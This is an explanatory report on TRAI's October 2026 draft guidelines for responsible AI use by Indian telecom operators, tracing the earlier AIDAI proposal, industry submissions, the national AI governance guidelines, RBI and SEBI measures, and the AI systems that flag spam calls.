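# TRAI's October 2026 draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in Indian telecom networks

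## Who regulates Indian telecoms, and what operators use AI for

On 30 October 2026 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines on how telecom companies should use artificial intelligence (AI) in their networks and services. According to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*, the draft would have each company adopt a board-approved AI policy, classify its AI systems as high, medium or low risk, make sure people can supervise them, and report serious AI incidents to TRAI. Companies would be responsible for the results whether they built the AI or bought it.

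TRAI says its draft is meant to apply the India AI Governance Guidelines to telecoms. The central government released those guidelines in February 2026. They cover all sectors and are based on seven principles. Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), which relays the official statement, gives 27 November as the last day for written comments.

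### The authorities and the operators

TRAI, a statutory body, regulates matters such as service quality and spam, and advises the government on many others. The Department of Telecommunications (DoT), part of the Ministry of Communications, licenses the operators and sets the security rules for their networks. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) handles general AI policy.

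On large policy questions, DoT usually asks TRAI for recommendations, and the government then decides. TRAI's earlier work on AI followed this process, with DoT writing to it in June 2019 and TRAI (2023) releasing its recommendations in July 2023. TRAI addresses the October 2026 draft, by contrast, directly to the companies.

India had 1.306 billion mobile connections at the end of October 2026, and four operators held almost all of them. Reliance Jio, Bharti Airtel and Vodafone Idea are private, and BSNL (Bharat Sanchar Nigam Limited) is state-owned. The table combines TRAI figures reported in Business Standard's *Telecom subscriber base rises to 137.46 cr; Jio leads net additions* (2026) and Baburajan's *Airtel Beats Jio in Mobile Subscriber Additions in October 2026* (2026).

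| Operator | Mobile connections, end of October 2026 | Market share | Of these, machine connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance Jio | 513.7 million | 39.34% | 28.5 million |
| Bharti Airtel | 496.9 million | 38.05% | 91.0 million |
| Vodafone Idea | 200.0 million | 15.35% | 24.3 million |
| BSNL | 94.8 million | 7.26% | 5.1 million |

The machine connections in the last column are SIM cards inside devices such as electricity meters and vehicles. India has about 149 million of them. Excluding them leaves 1.157 billion consumer SIMs, and Jio and Airtel are no longer nearly tied, with about 485 million for Jio and 406 million for Airtel. With or without machine connections, the two companies' decisions about AI will affect more than three quarters of the country's mobile connections.

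### What AI does inside a network

Most of the AI that operators use is machine learning. Engineers use software to fit a statistical model to many past examples. The model then scores new cases by estimating, for example, how busy a cell tower will be at six o'clock, how likely a battery is to fail, or how closely a phone number's activity resembles a spammer's. A person or another program acts on the score.

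Managing traffic is the least visible use. A mobile network divides the country into small areas called cells, and the load on each varies with the time of day, the weather and festivals. The operator records this load continuously, and a model trained on the records forecasts each cell's load for the next few hours. Control software uses the forecast to move some phones to a neighbouring cell, open another frequency band, or switch off idle radio equipment at night to save power. New measurements then correct the next forecast. The Hitavada's *AI becoming integral to how networks are designed, experienced* (2026) reports that in March 2026 TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, listed self-optimising networks, spectrum management and energy efficiency among the things AI already makes possible.

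Fault prediction works on a similar loop. Network equipment continuously reports temperatures, voltages and error counts. A model compares the latest readings with those that preceded past breakdowns, and if they are similar enough, the system orders a repair or routes traffic around the suspect part. Operators and equipment makers presented uses of this sort at a TRAI event in January 2026, and TRAI (2026) described the result as a move from reactive to "predictive and self-healing" operations. Because this is the industry's own account, it is decent evidence that operators use these tools but weaker evidence of how well they work.

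Other systems deal with customers directly. Before activating a SIM, an operator must verify the buyer's identity, a step known as KYC ("know your customer"). An automated check reads the identity document, compares its photograph with a live picture of the applicant, and produces a similarity score. The application goes through if the score is above a threshold; otherwise a member of staff takes over or the system refuses it. The Free Press Journal says that Jio and Airtel already use AI for customer identification and fraud prevention, though this is the newspaper's own remark, not part of the draft.

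Once the customer has signed up, operators use other models to choose which plan or data pack to offer based on usage, a practice that participants at TRAI's January event also described. Automated assistants answer queries by converting speech to text, identifying what the caller wants, looking up the account, and replying or transferring the call to a person. The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports that Lahoti has suggested also using these assistants to warn people, in their own language, during a suspicious call.

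### Flagging spam

Spam detection is the use of AI for which India publishes regular figures, and the one where an automated score most clearly affects ordinary people. Indian telemarketers have to register, but most complaints are about callers who have not. In January 2025, 134,821 of 148,120 complaints were about unregistered senders, according to the Ministry of Communications' *DOT and TRAI have taken widespread action for curbing spam calls* (2026). Because these callers are not on any list, operators use AI to infer from how they behave that they are spammers.

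For example, when a subscriber receives a call from another network, the receiving operator's system checks how many calls the number makes and how fast, how often the sender changes SIM cards, and whether the pattern resembles that of an automated dialler. The TRAI official Sanjay Kumar lists these signals in *Combating Fraud* (2026). If the number scores badly enough, the system marks it as suspected spam, and the subscriber can see the warning before answering.

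The receiving operator must then pass the number to the caller's own operator within two hours, through a ledger that the operators share. TRAI imposed that deadline in a direction of 27 February 2026 (Indian Infrastructure, *TRAI directs telcos to share AI-based spam data on DLT platform*). According to the law firm AZB & Partners (2026), the caller's operator then notifies the sender, searches its identity records for other connections in the same name, and acts if several of them are flagged within a set period. Under a 2026 amendment to the spam rules, operators must act on AI flags even when no customer has complained (Rakshit Kumar, *Trai Orders Telecom Firms To Act Against AI-Flagged Spammers Without Consumer Complaints*).

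Between July and September 2026, these systems flagged 19.9 billion calls and text messages, according to Prokerala's *Govt takes action against over 1.24 lakh telecom resources in Q3* (2026). That is about 216 million a day. Calls made up 18.28 billion of the total, or roughly one in every 39 calls on Indian networks, based on figures in Business Standard's *Trai sees drop in spam calls on network* (2026). IANS's *Govt takes action against 183,000 telecom resources, blacklists 263 senders* reports that the systems flagged 24.43 billion calls and messages in the previous quarter, which is about 268 million a day.

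The drop in flags may not mean that spam declined, because customers' complaints rose by about 41 per cent, from 1.085 million to 1.529 million. Spam may have fallen while people became readier to report it, since nearly 93 per cent of the complaints came through TRAI's own app. Or spammers may have learned to stay under the flagging thresholds. The number of flags doesn't show which happened, because it doesn't measure how often the flags were correct.

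Sources also differ on what a flag does. Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections* (2026), in its summary of a February 2026 conference session, says AI blocks hundreds of millions of spam calls daily. The official statement on the July to September figures says instead that flags let people choose whether to pick up. Indian Infrastructure adds that TRAI stopped short of ordering operators to block suspected numbers, after operators objected to earlier proposals. So for most of those 216 million daily flags, the immediate effect is a warning on a screen. Stronger measures come later and are much rarer. In the same quarter, suspected senders received 4.59 million warnings, and about 124,000 "telecom resources" (phone numbers and similar connections) received penalties ranging from a bar on outgoing calls to long-term disconnection.

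### How these systems go wrong

According to the Free Press Journal's summary of the draft, TRAI's stated concerns are algorithmic bias, unexpected model behaviour and cyberattacks.

Bias means that a system makes more mistakes about one group than another. A face-matching model that has seen few examples of some kinds of face will wrongly reject more applicants with those faces. If a spam detector looks for large numbers of short calls to strangers, it may wrongly flag delivery riders and small traders looking for customers more often than salaried office workers.

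Unexpected behaviour often occurs because conditions have changed since a model's training data was collected. When a new tariff alters how long people talk, or a festival pushes call volumes far above normal, the same thresholds begin to flag different people even though the software has not changed. This kind of failure is hard to detect from the system's own output, because its scores look as certain as before.

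Attackers can study what a detector looks for. A spammer who knows that it checks calling speed can spread the same campaign over more SIM cards. Someone with access to a traffic model's input data could do more harm by causing the control software to give a busy area too little capacity. Lahoti has said that AI helps both sides in fraud, since it detects suspicious patterns and also makes scams more convincing.

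Any of these becomes a public problem at scale. A clerk's mistake harms one applicant, but a badly placed threshold affects everyone on the wrong side of it at once. If one in a hundred of the daily flags were mistaken (an illustrative figure, not a measured rate), more than two million legitimate calls and messages would carry a spam warning every day. The rule that operators act only when several of a sender's connections are flagged gives some protection against isolated errors, but less when errors are correlated. A small firm with ten lines uses them all in much the same way, so a model that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the rest.

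Lahoti told an industry event in September 2026 that operators should plan especially for an automated decision that someone needs to override quickly and for an AI function that stops working while the service depends on it. The second situation concerns the network more than the customer. If an operator has let its manual procedures lapse, the AI becomes a single point of failure.

### Documented cases in India

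The best documented Indian case of mislabelling involves the caller-identification app Truecaller rather than an operator's own AI. Truecaller put spam labels on calls from numbers beginning with 1600, which Indian banks, insurers and government bodies use to ring customers, and from the 140 series, which telemarketers use. Free Press Journal's *Stop Displaying Spam Labels On Calls* reports that TRAI directed such apps to stop, on the grounds that these are official business lines and that users' spam reports could lead people to block genuine calls.

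In July 2026, TRAI and Truecaller were in dispute over a softer label, "frequently blocked". TRAI said the label could mislead consumers and damage trust in legitimate calls. Truecaller replied that spam had increased since TRAI mandated the dedicated number series and restricted spam labels, according to IANS (2026), in *TRAI Objects to Truecaller's 'Frequently Blocked' Tag for 1600 Series*. Both may have a point. The label can accurately show that users often block a number but still mislead them about who is calling. Customers can be harmed if this confusion leads them to ignore a real fraud alert from their bank.

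Truecaller relied on reports from its users, so the case is little evidence of how accurate the operators' behavioural models are, but it does show that legitimate callers, including important ones, can be labelled as spam. Unlike an app, the operators can also cut off a connection. According to Business Standard, Airtel disconnected 7,889 telecom resources for repeated spam violations between July and September 2026, Jio 4,963, Vodafone Idea 355 and BSNL none. That is about 16 per million mobile connections at Airtel, 10 at Jio and fewer than two at Vodafone Idea. Spammers may prefer some networks to others, or the operators may apply different standards. If the standards differ, a caller's chance of losing a number depends partly on which operator they use.

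These totals do not separate spammers from people disconnected by mistake. In his September speech, Lahoti warned that a legitimate customer or business that a system wrongly marks as harmful could face disrupted service, a damaged reputation or denial of access, but he did not describe an actual case. He wanted automated risk ratings to come with suitable thresholds, safeguards and a means of review.

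## 2018 to 2023: TRAI recommends a statutory AI regulator

TRAI's work on AI started from one clause in the National Digital Communications Policy of 2018. The clause called for using AI and big data (the very large datasets that networks produce) to improve service quality, radio spectrum management, and the security and reliability of networks. It did not mention risk or regulation. On 6 June 2019, DoT asked TRAI for recommendations on the clause.

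TRAI took three years to turn the request into a public consultation, and broadened its scope. It held an online conference with operators and technology suppliers in August 2020. Its *Consultation Paper on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector*, dated 5 August 2022, argued that future networks would supply computing power and storage as well as connections, and would help other industries run their AI models. The paper therefore asked about AI in other sectors too. One question was whether India needed a body to check compliance with AI rules, either for telecom alone or for all sectors.

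Twenty-two respondents sent comments, including GSMA (2022), the global association of mobile operators. TRAI held an online discussion in February 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT by then, and TRAI later noted that the chatbot had sped up the debate over regulation.

### What the industry told TRAI

Reliance Jio (2022) opposed a new AI regulator and asked TRAI not to consider recommendations on AI in telecom until others had acted. It wanted Parliament to pass a data protection law, since the government had withdrawn its earlier bill, and it wanted the government to add rules for non-personal data. It also wanted a new expert advisory body, with members from industry, academia, law and government but no statutory powers, to write principles of responsible AI.

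Licences and existing laws already bound operators on privacy, cybersecurity, consumer protection and competition, and Jio said these dealt with most of the risks. It also argued that AI was at an early stage and premature legislation could stifle it, and that the same rules would not suit every use because the risks differ. Jio wanted each existing regulator to handle AI in its own field, with the advisory body helping it to identify risks and apply the principles.

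The last of these is Jio's best argument. If the telecom, banking and insurance regulators each defined fair AI in their own way, a supplier selling the same identity check to all three industries could face three sets of duties. Agreed principles would reduce that problem.

But Jio's sequence had no deadline, and TRAI could not speed up any of the steps. A data protection law would also cover only part of the problem, because it would do little about a traffic model that gives a busy area too little capacity. Jio itself described harms beyond privacy, such as wrong decisions that shut people out of a service and complex models whose reasoning nobody can explain.

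Jio was more accommodating about the content of the rules. It said that high-risk AI needs human oversight, that companies should document their data and algorithms so that someone can trace a mistaken decision, and that a system should have a fallback, such as asking a human operator before it continues. But it wanted certification of AI products to stay voluntary, like the ISI quality mark on Indian goods. It would have disagreed with a regulator mostly about who wrote the rules, when, and how strictly they applied.

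COAI (2022), the industry body of the large mobile operators, told TRAI to leave AI to the market for now and wrote that "NO compliance requirement should be proposed on the industry". It argued that a regulator should intervene only after a demonstrable market failure that affects consumers and is clearly due to AI, and that a national body covering every sector could come later. COAI was also content to postpone the advisory body and principles that Jio wanted in place before TRAI acted.

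The two submissions are not independent, since both contain an almost identical sentence on why a data protection law must come first. COAI also said that biased data would not be an issue in telecom because of the sector's "robust systems". A few paragraphs later it explained how biased data gets into AI models, but it did not say why telecom data would be exempt.

Both called AI "nascent", which is hard to accept given another operator's evidence. Tata Communications (2022) told TRAI that a machine-learning system was successfully diagnosing 85 per cent of the most severe faults in its network services. Software was also processing 75 per cent of its customers' complaint emails with no human involvement. These are the company's own figures, and its submission describes services for businesses more than for households, but the email system was already past the experimental stage.

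The software trade association NASSCOM and the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) took a middle position. Their *NASSCOM & DSCI feedback to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* (2022) called it premature to create either an AI regulator for telecom or a common one for all sectors. They proposed that the government first pass a data protection law, then use a single risk-assessment method across sectors to find high-risk uses of AI, check which of those existing laws already covered, and write new rules only for the gaps. They also wanted an independent office to coordinate the ministries, pointing out that TRAI's paper listed 14 separate government initiatives on AI.

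*Response to Consultation Paper on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, submitted by an individual, proposes a common national body to ensure compliance, perhaps under NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The body would include telecom, banking and insurance regulators, as well as consumer and human-rights representatives.

### The authority TRAI proposed

In its *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023), published on 20 July, TRAI urged the government to adopt a regulatory framework for AI immediately. It cited biased training data, systems whose decisions outsiders cannot examine, surveillance, and disinformation. It considered self-regulation useful but insufficient, because the government cannot directly enforce a voluntary code and has difficulty telling whether companies follow it.

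The main proposal was an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India (AIDAI). TRAI gave it 25 functions in three groups:

- **Regulation.** AIDAI would make regulations on AI, define principles of responsible AI and decide how they apply to different uses. It would make sure that the principles covered a system's whole life, from design to later refinement, and would write model governance frameworks and ethical codes for organisations to adopt.
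- **Recommendations.** AIDAI would advise the government on enforcement, on accrediting laboratories to test AI products, and on skills and infrastructure. Eight of the 12 functions in this group concern data, including how governments and companies should digitise, share and sell it.
- **Other work.** AIDAI could run regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test products under supervision, and cooperate with sector regulators and foreign authorities.

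The emphasis on data came from an earlier proposal. In November 2022 TRAI had recommended a separate Data Digitization and Monetization Council, and it now proposed to rename that council AIDAI and add AI to its duties. AIDAI would have two rather different jobs, promoting the sharing and sale of data and policing the systems trained on it. Its listed functions include monitoring the enforcement framework and making recommendations about it, but no express power to inspect or fine a company.

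TRAI also recommended amending the TRAI Act so that it could take on AIDAI's functions itself, saying that too many statutory bodies cause confusion. The "independent statutory authority" could therefore have been the telecom regulator with a much larger remit. MeitY would have been the administrative ministry for AI, although TRAI usually deals with DoT. Using an existing regulator would have saved time because it already has staff and procedures. But TRAI's experience is in telecoms, and its examples of high-risk AI came mostly from healthcare, credit, education, employment and policing.

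A multi-stakeholder body would advise AIDAI. It would have up to 16 members: one each from six ministries and departments, four from industry, two from academic and research institutes, a legal expert, a cybersecurity expert, and up to two others. TRAI reserved no seat for consumers, so their representatives could have joined only in the last two places. It partly made up for this by recommending that AIDAI consult openly on all its regulatory decisions.

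### Rules graded by risk

TRAI proposed to regulate particular uses of AI according to the harm they could do, because small firms might be unable to meet the same duties for every AI system. For high-risk uses that directly affect people, companies would have to meet legally binding obligations before putting a system into service. Limited-risk uses, such as chatbots, would have lighter duties, mainly transparency. Uses with minimal or no risk would have few rules or none.

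A table in the recommendations shows how this might work, using five principles drawn from those of the OECD: inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. All five apply to a high-risk system, such as one dealing with public health, but only transparency and explainability applies to a low-risk one. TRAI offered the table as a suggestion and left the final version to AIDAI.

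The approach resembles the European Union's draft AI Act, which TRAI described at length, but TRAI left out the European category of banned uses.

The test of direct effect on people gives mixed results when applied to a telecom network. Face matching for a new SIM would probably count as high risk, since TRAI named facial recognition among the systems that need strict rules. A model that steers traffic between cells makes no decisions about individuals, so it could end up in a lower category even though its failure might cut off a whole district. The table has a similar weakness. The transparency principle would apply to a customer-service chatbot with access to account details, but the security and accountability principles would not.

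TRAI's advice on telecom mostly called for using more AI. DoT already had a face-recognition system, ASTRA, that searched monthly data from operators for SIMs obtained with forged identities. TRAI wanted AI to help check in real time whether a buyer had reached the legal limit on connections. It also asked for changes to telegraph law and licences so that it could order operators to use automated systems to monitor bulk messages continuously. It attached no specific safeguards to either proposal, so a customer wrongly flagged by such a system would have had to rely on the general framework.

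### Why TRAI wanted one framework for every sector

In its covering letter to the Ministry of Communications, TRAI (2023) wrote that a framework for telecom "cannot be treated in isolation". The full recommendations give two main reasons. The same AI applications are used in many industries and fall under many government agencies, and some of the risks fall under no existing regulator.

The first ground is persuasive for systems such as identity checks, which banks and operators both use. The second shows that India may need a body to cover the gaps, but not that a sector regulator must wait for it before dealing with risks in its own field. The recommendations themselves mention a counterexample in India's securities regulator, SEBI, which since 2019 has required stockbrokers, mutual funds and other market firms to report the AI systems they use. In 2021 NITI Aayog had also suggested an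 arrangement close to what Jio wanted, in which existing regulators would continue to oversee AI in their own areas for the time being, with an independent council to advise them.

### What became of the recommendations

In August 2025, more than two years after TRAI published its recommendations, its chairman, Lahoti, said they were with the government, according to Lokmat Times' *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review; MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI* (2025). He also said that MeitY had started projects with research bodies and universities on how to test whether AI is trustworthy. As far as public sources show, the government has never created AIDAI or given its functions to TRAI.

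Telecom operators went ahead with AI anyway. When TRAI ordered them in February 2026 to share their AI spam flags, India had no AI authority to set standards for the models that produced the flags.

The October 2026 draft still grades AI by risk, but each telecom company would classify its own systems, whereas in 2023 TRAI wanted a public authority to decide which principles applied to which uses. The draft drops that authority and the statutory framework for all sectors. It applies only to telecom and takes its principles from the central government's earlier India AI Governance Guidelines. Jio had asked for this order in 2022, with general principles set before the telecom regulator acted.

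## 2024 to September 2026: India chooses guidelines over an AI law

While TRAI's 2023 recommendations were still with the government, India's AI policy was being written elsewhere. The government had set up an advisory group on AI in 2023 under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee of that group drafted a report on AI governance, which MeitY published in January 2025 and which drew more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025, MeitY appointed a new committee, chaired by IIT Madras professor Balaraman Ravindran, to review the comments and write the final text. The committee included officials from MeitY and DoT and a partner in a law firm, but nobody from TRAI.

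*India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) advised against a separate AI law for the time being and recommended relying on existing laws, sector regulators and voluntary commitments instead.

The guidelines are dated to both November 2025 and February 2026. MeitY released the text on 5 November 2025, according to *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), and a law firm's summary, JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025), appeared the same month. The February date comes from the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau dated 15 February, describes them as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026". But it sets out the same principles and action plan, and its references include a government file from November 2025.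 The February release was therefore a second presentation of the November text, and operators had been able to read the principles for almost a year when TRAI published its draft.

### The seven principles

The committee calls its principles sutras, a Sanskrit word for short rules. It adapted them from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank.

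1. Trust is the Foundation: people will not adopt AI widely unless they can trust the technology, the organisations that build it and the institutions that supervise it.
2. People First: humans should have final control over AI systems as far as possible.
3. Innovation over Restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
4. Fairness and Equity: developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
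5. Accountability: each company's responsibility should depend on what it does, the risk of harm and the care the rules expect of it.
6. Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get clear explanations of how a system works, as far as is technically feasible.
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should withstand shocks, detect anomalies early and use resources efficiently.

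Few people would object to most of these principles, and two of them include qualifications ("as far as possible", "technically feasible") that a company could interpret very loosely. Innovation over Restraint is the distinctive one. Read literally, it favours innovation only when other things are equal. Suppose an operator is deciding whether a model may disconnect suspected spammers without a human check. Automation would probably stop more spam but also cut off more innocent people, so the principle does not settle the matter. Somebody still has to decide how many wrongful disconnections are acceptable, and the committee left decisions of that kind to sector regulators.

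### Why the committee did not want an AI law

The committee mainly argued that existing laws already cover many of the harms people cause with AI. Using a deepfake to impersonate someone can be an offence under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. Training a model on personal data without consent falls under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, and misleading advertisements for an AI service fall under consumer law. Ravindran and colleagues concluded that a separate law was "not needed given the current assessment of risks".

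They also proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. RBI would deal with AI in banking, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) in the securities markets, and TRAI in telecoms. Each would issue rules for its sector, enforce the law, supervise compliance and handle grievances.

The existing laws were not fully ready. Parliament had passed the data protection act in August 2023, but it was not yet in force when the committee wrote because the government had not notified the rules. The Information Technology Act of 2000 gives "intermediaries", which include telecom operators, search engines and cyber cafes, immunity for other people's content if they do not select or modify it. The committee doubted that this immunity would cover many AI systems that generate or alter content, and it wanted the act amended. It also called for an urgent review of other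 laws, including the one against prenatal sex selection, which people could evade by using an AI model to read radiology images.

The committee did not oppose legislation in general. Its action plan includes legal amendments in the medium term and new laws for emerging risks in the long term, but gives no years for either.

Its advice to regulators is the part most relevant to TRAI. Regulators should give priority to real and present harm, or to threats to life, livelihood or well-being. They should choose the least burdensome instrument that achieves the aim, and avoid mandatory approvals and licensing conditions unless necessary. An operator could quote this advice against almost any new duty. TRAI would have a good answer if a faulty system can cut people off from a phone number they need for work, but a weaker one if the duty is mostly paperwork about low-risk software.

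### Three bodies without powers to punish

The committee proposed two new bodies and a larger role for a third.

The AI Governance Group would be a small, permanent body that coordinates AI policy across ministries and regulators, studies emerging risks and looks for gaps in the law. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair it. The suggested members include MeitY, DoT, the home and foreign ministries, TRAI, RBI, SEBI and the Competition Commission. MeitY would appoint a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to brief the group on new AI capabilities, regulatory gaps and developments abroad. Its members would be specialists in machine learning, law, public administration and national security.

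The committee wanted the existing AI Safety Institute to test AI systems, draft standards, train officials and represent India in the international network of such institutes.

None of the three would have an express power to inspect or fine a company. AIDAI, the authority TRAI proposed in 2023, would have made its own regulations, whereas the AI Governance Group would coordinate the bodies that make them. The group is closer to the office that NASSCOM and DSCI asked for in 2022 to coordinate the ministries, but they wanted that office to be independent, and the group would consist mostly of the agencies it coordinates. TRAI would take part in the coordination and keep its existing authority over telecoms.

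In mid-February 2026, three months after MeitY released the guidelines, PIB still listed setting up the group and the expert committee as short-term tasks. The safety institute was the only one of the three bodies clearly in place.

### Accountability, voluntary measures and incidents

The committee favoured graded liability, with a company's responsibility depending on its role, the risk it could have anticipated and the care it took. AI systems are probabilistic and can cause harm despite reasonable precautions, so RBI's committee had asked supervisors to tolerate first-time or one-off errors. Ravindran's committee noted this but insisted that "rule of law is paramount", and left enforcement strategy to each regulator.

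For most other purposes they relied on voluntary measures such as codes of practice, technical standards and self-certification. A low-risk application might need only basic commitments, such as transparency reports and a way to complain, while high-risk uses in sensitive sectors would need further safeguards. To encourage companies to sign up, the government could offer access to regulatory sandboxes, official ratings and technical help. Competitors and civil society would watch for violations, and parliamentary committees could question firms about their promises.

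This depends heavily on reputation, which may not work well in telecoms. People often can't tell whether software or a member of staff refused their SIM application, let alone whether the software was biased. Customers can't easily punish conduct they don't see, and they have few other operators to switch to because four hold nearly the whole market.

The guidelines also vary in what they treat as voluntary. The committee recommended that the government "mandate" grievance mechanisms and "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors that involve critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it names telecom networks as an example of such infrastructure. In its advice to industry, however, it lists grievance mechanisms among the things that should guide companies. The difference is partly deliberate, because the committee expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory baseline requirements as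 the industry matured, with sector regulators enforcing them.

The committee made a useful exception on human oversight. In high-speed algorithmic trading, a person cannot review each decision in time, so the committee suggested circuit breakers, automated checks and limits built into the system. Network software that steers traffic between cells poses a similar problem. An engineer cannot approve every adjustment, but can limit how far the software may cut a cell's capacity before it must stop and needs approval to continue.

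The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly and may cause harm. India had little evidence about which harms AI was causing, and the committee wanted that evidence before deciding how to classify risks. Regulators could keep databases for their own sectors in a common format that the national database could search. A telecom standards body had already drafted such a format. Individuals and organisations could report incidents, and companies would do so confidentially and without the threat of penalties.

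Removing penalties should bring in more reports, because people are slow to volunteer information that could get them fined. But it gives a company little reason to report a failure that nobody outside has noticed. A database built this way may cover incidents that were already public well and the rest poorly, which would make it a weak basis for a national risk classification. The committee planned only the groundwork in the short term and a working database in the medium term.

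### The finance regulators

RBI appointed its committee on 26 December 2024 to develop a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence, or FREE-AI. The committee's report, published in August 2025, contained seven principles and 26 recommendations. According to Independent Directors Databank (2025), the committee wanted financial companies to adopt board-approved AI policies and extend their product approval, consumer protection and audit procedures to AI, and it suggested lighter compliance for low-risk AI. Mondaq also lists incident reporting and a graded approach to liability among the proposals. The report included an outline of a board policy and a sample incident form (RBI, 2025).

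Among these regulators, the board-approved AI policy appeared first in finance, where an RBI committee recommended it about 14 months before TRAI's draft. RBI's 2016 cybersecurity framework had already called for board-approved cyber policies. An annex to the India AI Governance Guidelines summarises the committee's proposal, so it was easily available to TRAI.

RBI then turned to the risk from models of every kind. Its June 2026 draft would have barred any AI model that a bank could not shut down at once if it produced harmful or erroneous results, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). RBI finalised its norms on 3 December 2026, nearly five weeks after TRAI's draft (Suryaa News, 2026).

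EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that each institution needs a board-approved framework for model risk and has to sort its models into risk tiers, which it reviews at least once a year. The board's risk committee should approve high-tier models. The institution is responsible for a model's results even if it bought the model, and should arrange independent validation even if the supplier has provided a certificate. Staff must be able to intervene in, override, suspend or deactivate AI models. Reviews should also address decision fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests.

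The last requirement is sensible, because a reviewer who approves 400 machine decisions in a day may provide little real oversight, even if the process formally includes a human check. Covering all models also avoids arguments about what counts as AI, since a bank cannot escape the guidance by describing its credit-scoring software as ordinary statistics. However, the guidance addresses model risk in general, and RBI has said that further requirements specific to AI may follow.

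SEBI has moved more slowly. It published a consultation paper on responsible use of AI in June 2025. On 19 August 2026 its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said that the companies it regulates would remain responsible for the tools they use, according to IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026). Detailed guidelines were still on the way in mid-November, according to Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026) and Prokerala's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026). Pandey said they would come soon and include mandatory disclosures, accountability and human supervision of critical decisions. Dewan (2026), in *[Courting Controversy] AI Roulette* argues that the tiered rules SEBI proposed are needed because AI's risks in investment advice and compliance are opaque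 and could be catastrophic.

By early December 2026, RBI had issued final guidance, TRAI had published a draft and SEBI had promised guidance. All three were converging on similar content, with companies answerable for AI they did not build and people able to overrule it. This is some evidence that sector regulators can reach common positions without a statute. The uneven timing is less encouraging, because an investor harmed by an AI tool in 2026 had to rely on SEBI's general rules, while a bank's customer would soon be covered by more specific guidance.

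### What TRAI did in 2026

Lahoti, TRAI's chairman, spoke at events in the first weeks of 2026, ahead of the February summit. At one on AI in telecommunications, on 21 January, he called AI a key enabler of the sector's next phase (Republic World's *AI a Key Enabler for Next Phase of India’s Telecom Evolution*, 2026). He also said that transparency, accountability and human oversight were "indispensable" because automated decisions could affect millions of users (BestMediaInfo's *AI reshaping telecom operations, raises transparency and accountability concerns*).

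At a NASSCOM event before the summit, Lahoti put more weight on self-regulation. Board Stewardship's *TRAI Chief Anil Kumar Lahoti Urges Resilient AI Infrastructure & Strong Self-Regulation* reports that he supported voluntary commitments and self-certification as part of industry-led risk management. This is closer to the national guidelines than to TRAI's 2023 position that self-regulation was useful but insufficient. Lahoti also said before the summit that one operator had tagged more than 48 billion calls and 250 million text messages as spam and blocked nearly 320,000 fraudulent web links, according to TelecomTalk.

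TRAI held its own session, "Responsible AI in Telecom", at the summit on 20 February. Operators, DoT, GSMA and equipment makers including Ericsson and Nokia took part.

A week later TRAI issued its direction on sharing AI spam flags between operators. The direction took effect on 29 March, and DSCI (2026) explains that TRAI wanted to move away from a system that acts only after customers complain. On 13 March TRAI had also published a draft Third Amendment to its 2018 spam regulations, which would have required every operator that serves customers to run AI-based systems to detect and disrupt suspected spam senders.

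COAI (2026) replied with an alternative framework, which it had first sent to TRAI in a letter of 27 March. The framework was built around the AI detection systems that operators already run. In 2022 the association had asked for no compliance requirements on AI, so arguing in 2026 over how operators should use AI against spam was a considerable change, even if commercial interest explains part of it. TRAI has since amended the rules.

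TRAI used binding regulations to make operators act on the output of AI systems before it proposed guidelines for keeping such systems fair and under human control. This order is odd but understandable, since spam was an urgent public grievance and TRAI already had regulations it could amend. As a result, for at least part of 2026, operators had a firm duty to act on their models' output but no equally specific duty to test the models first.

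In his review of the second quarter, Lahoti wrote that regulation must meet present needs and anticipate new technologies and services (TRAI, 2026). He was much more specific in his speech to COAI on 14 September, where The Pioneer reports that he asked operators and technology companies to carry out risk assessments, keep logs of decisions and test models before deployment. He also said that high-impact systems should remain under human oversight, and that people should be able to audit them and intervene. The Sentinel's *AI can drive greater telecom network autonomy, but accountability remains crucial* (2026) reports that he also warned that automation must not weaken accountability.

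These requests complement one another. Suppose a model starts flagging a courier company's lines as spam. A test before deployment might have revealed that it misclassifies couriers as telemarketers. If nobody caught the error then, a log would show which signals led to the flags, and an employee with the power to override the model could clear the lines while engineers corrected it. Without the log, staff reviewing the courier's complaint would have only the complaint and the model's score to go on.

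In the same speech, Lahoti warned against both overly prescriptive rules and leaving new technologies outside the rules until problems appear. He wanted regulation to focus on outcomes and risks, such as the effect on consumers, security, whether someone can review an automated decision, and how customers obtain redress. He said it should not "lock the ecosystem into one architecture", but he thought common standards could make systems more secure and easier to coordinate.

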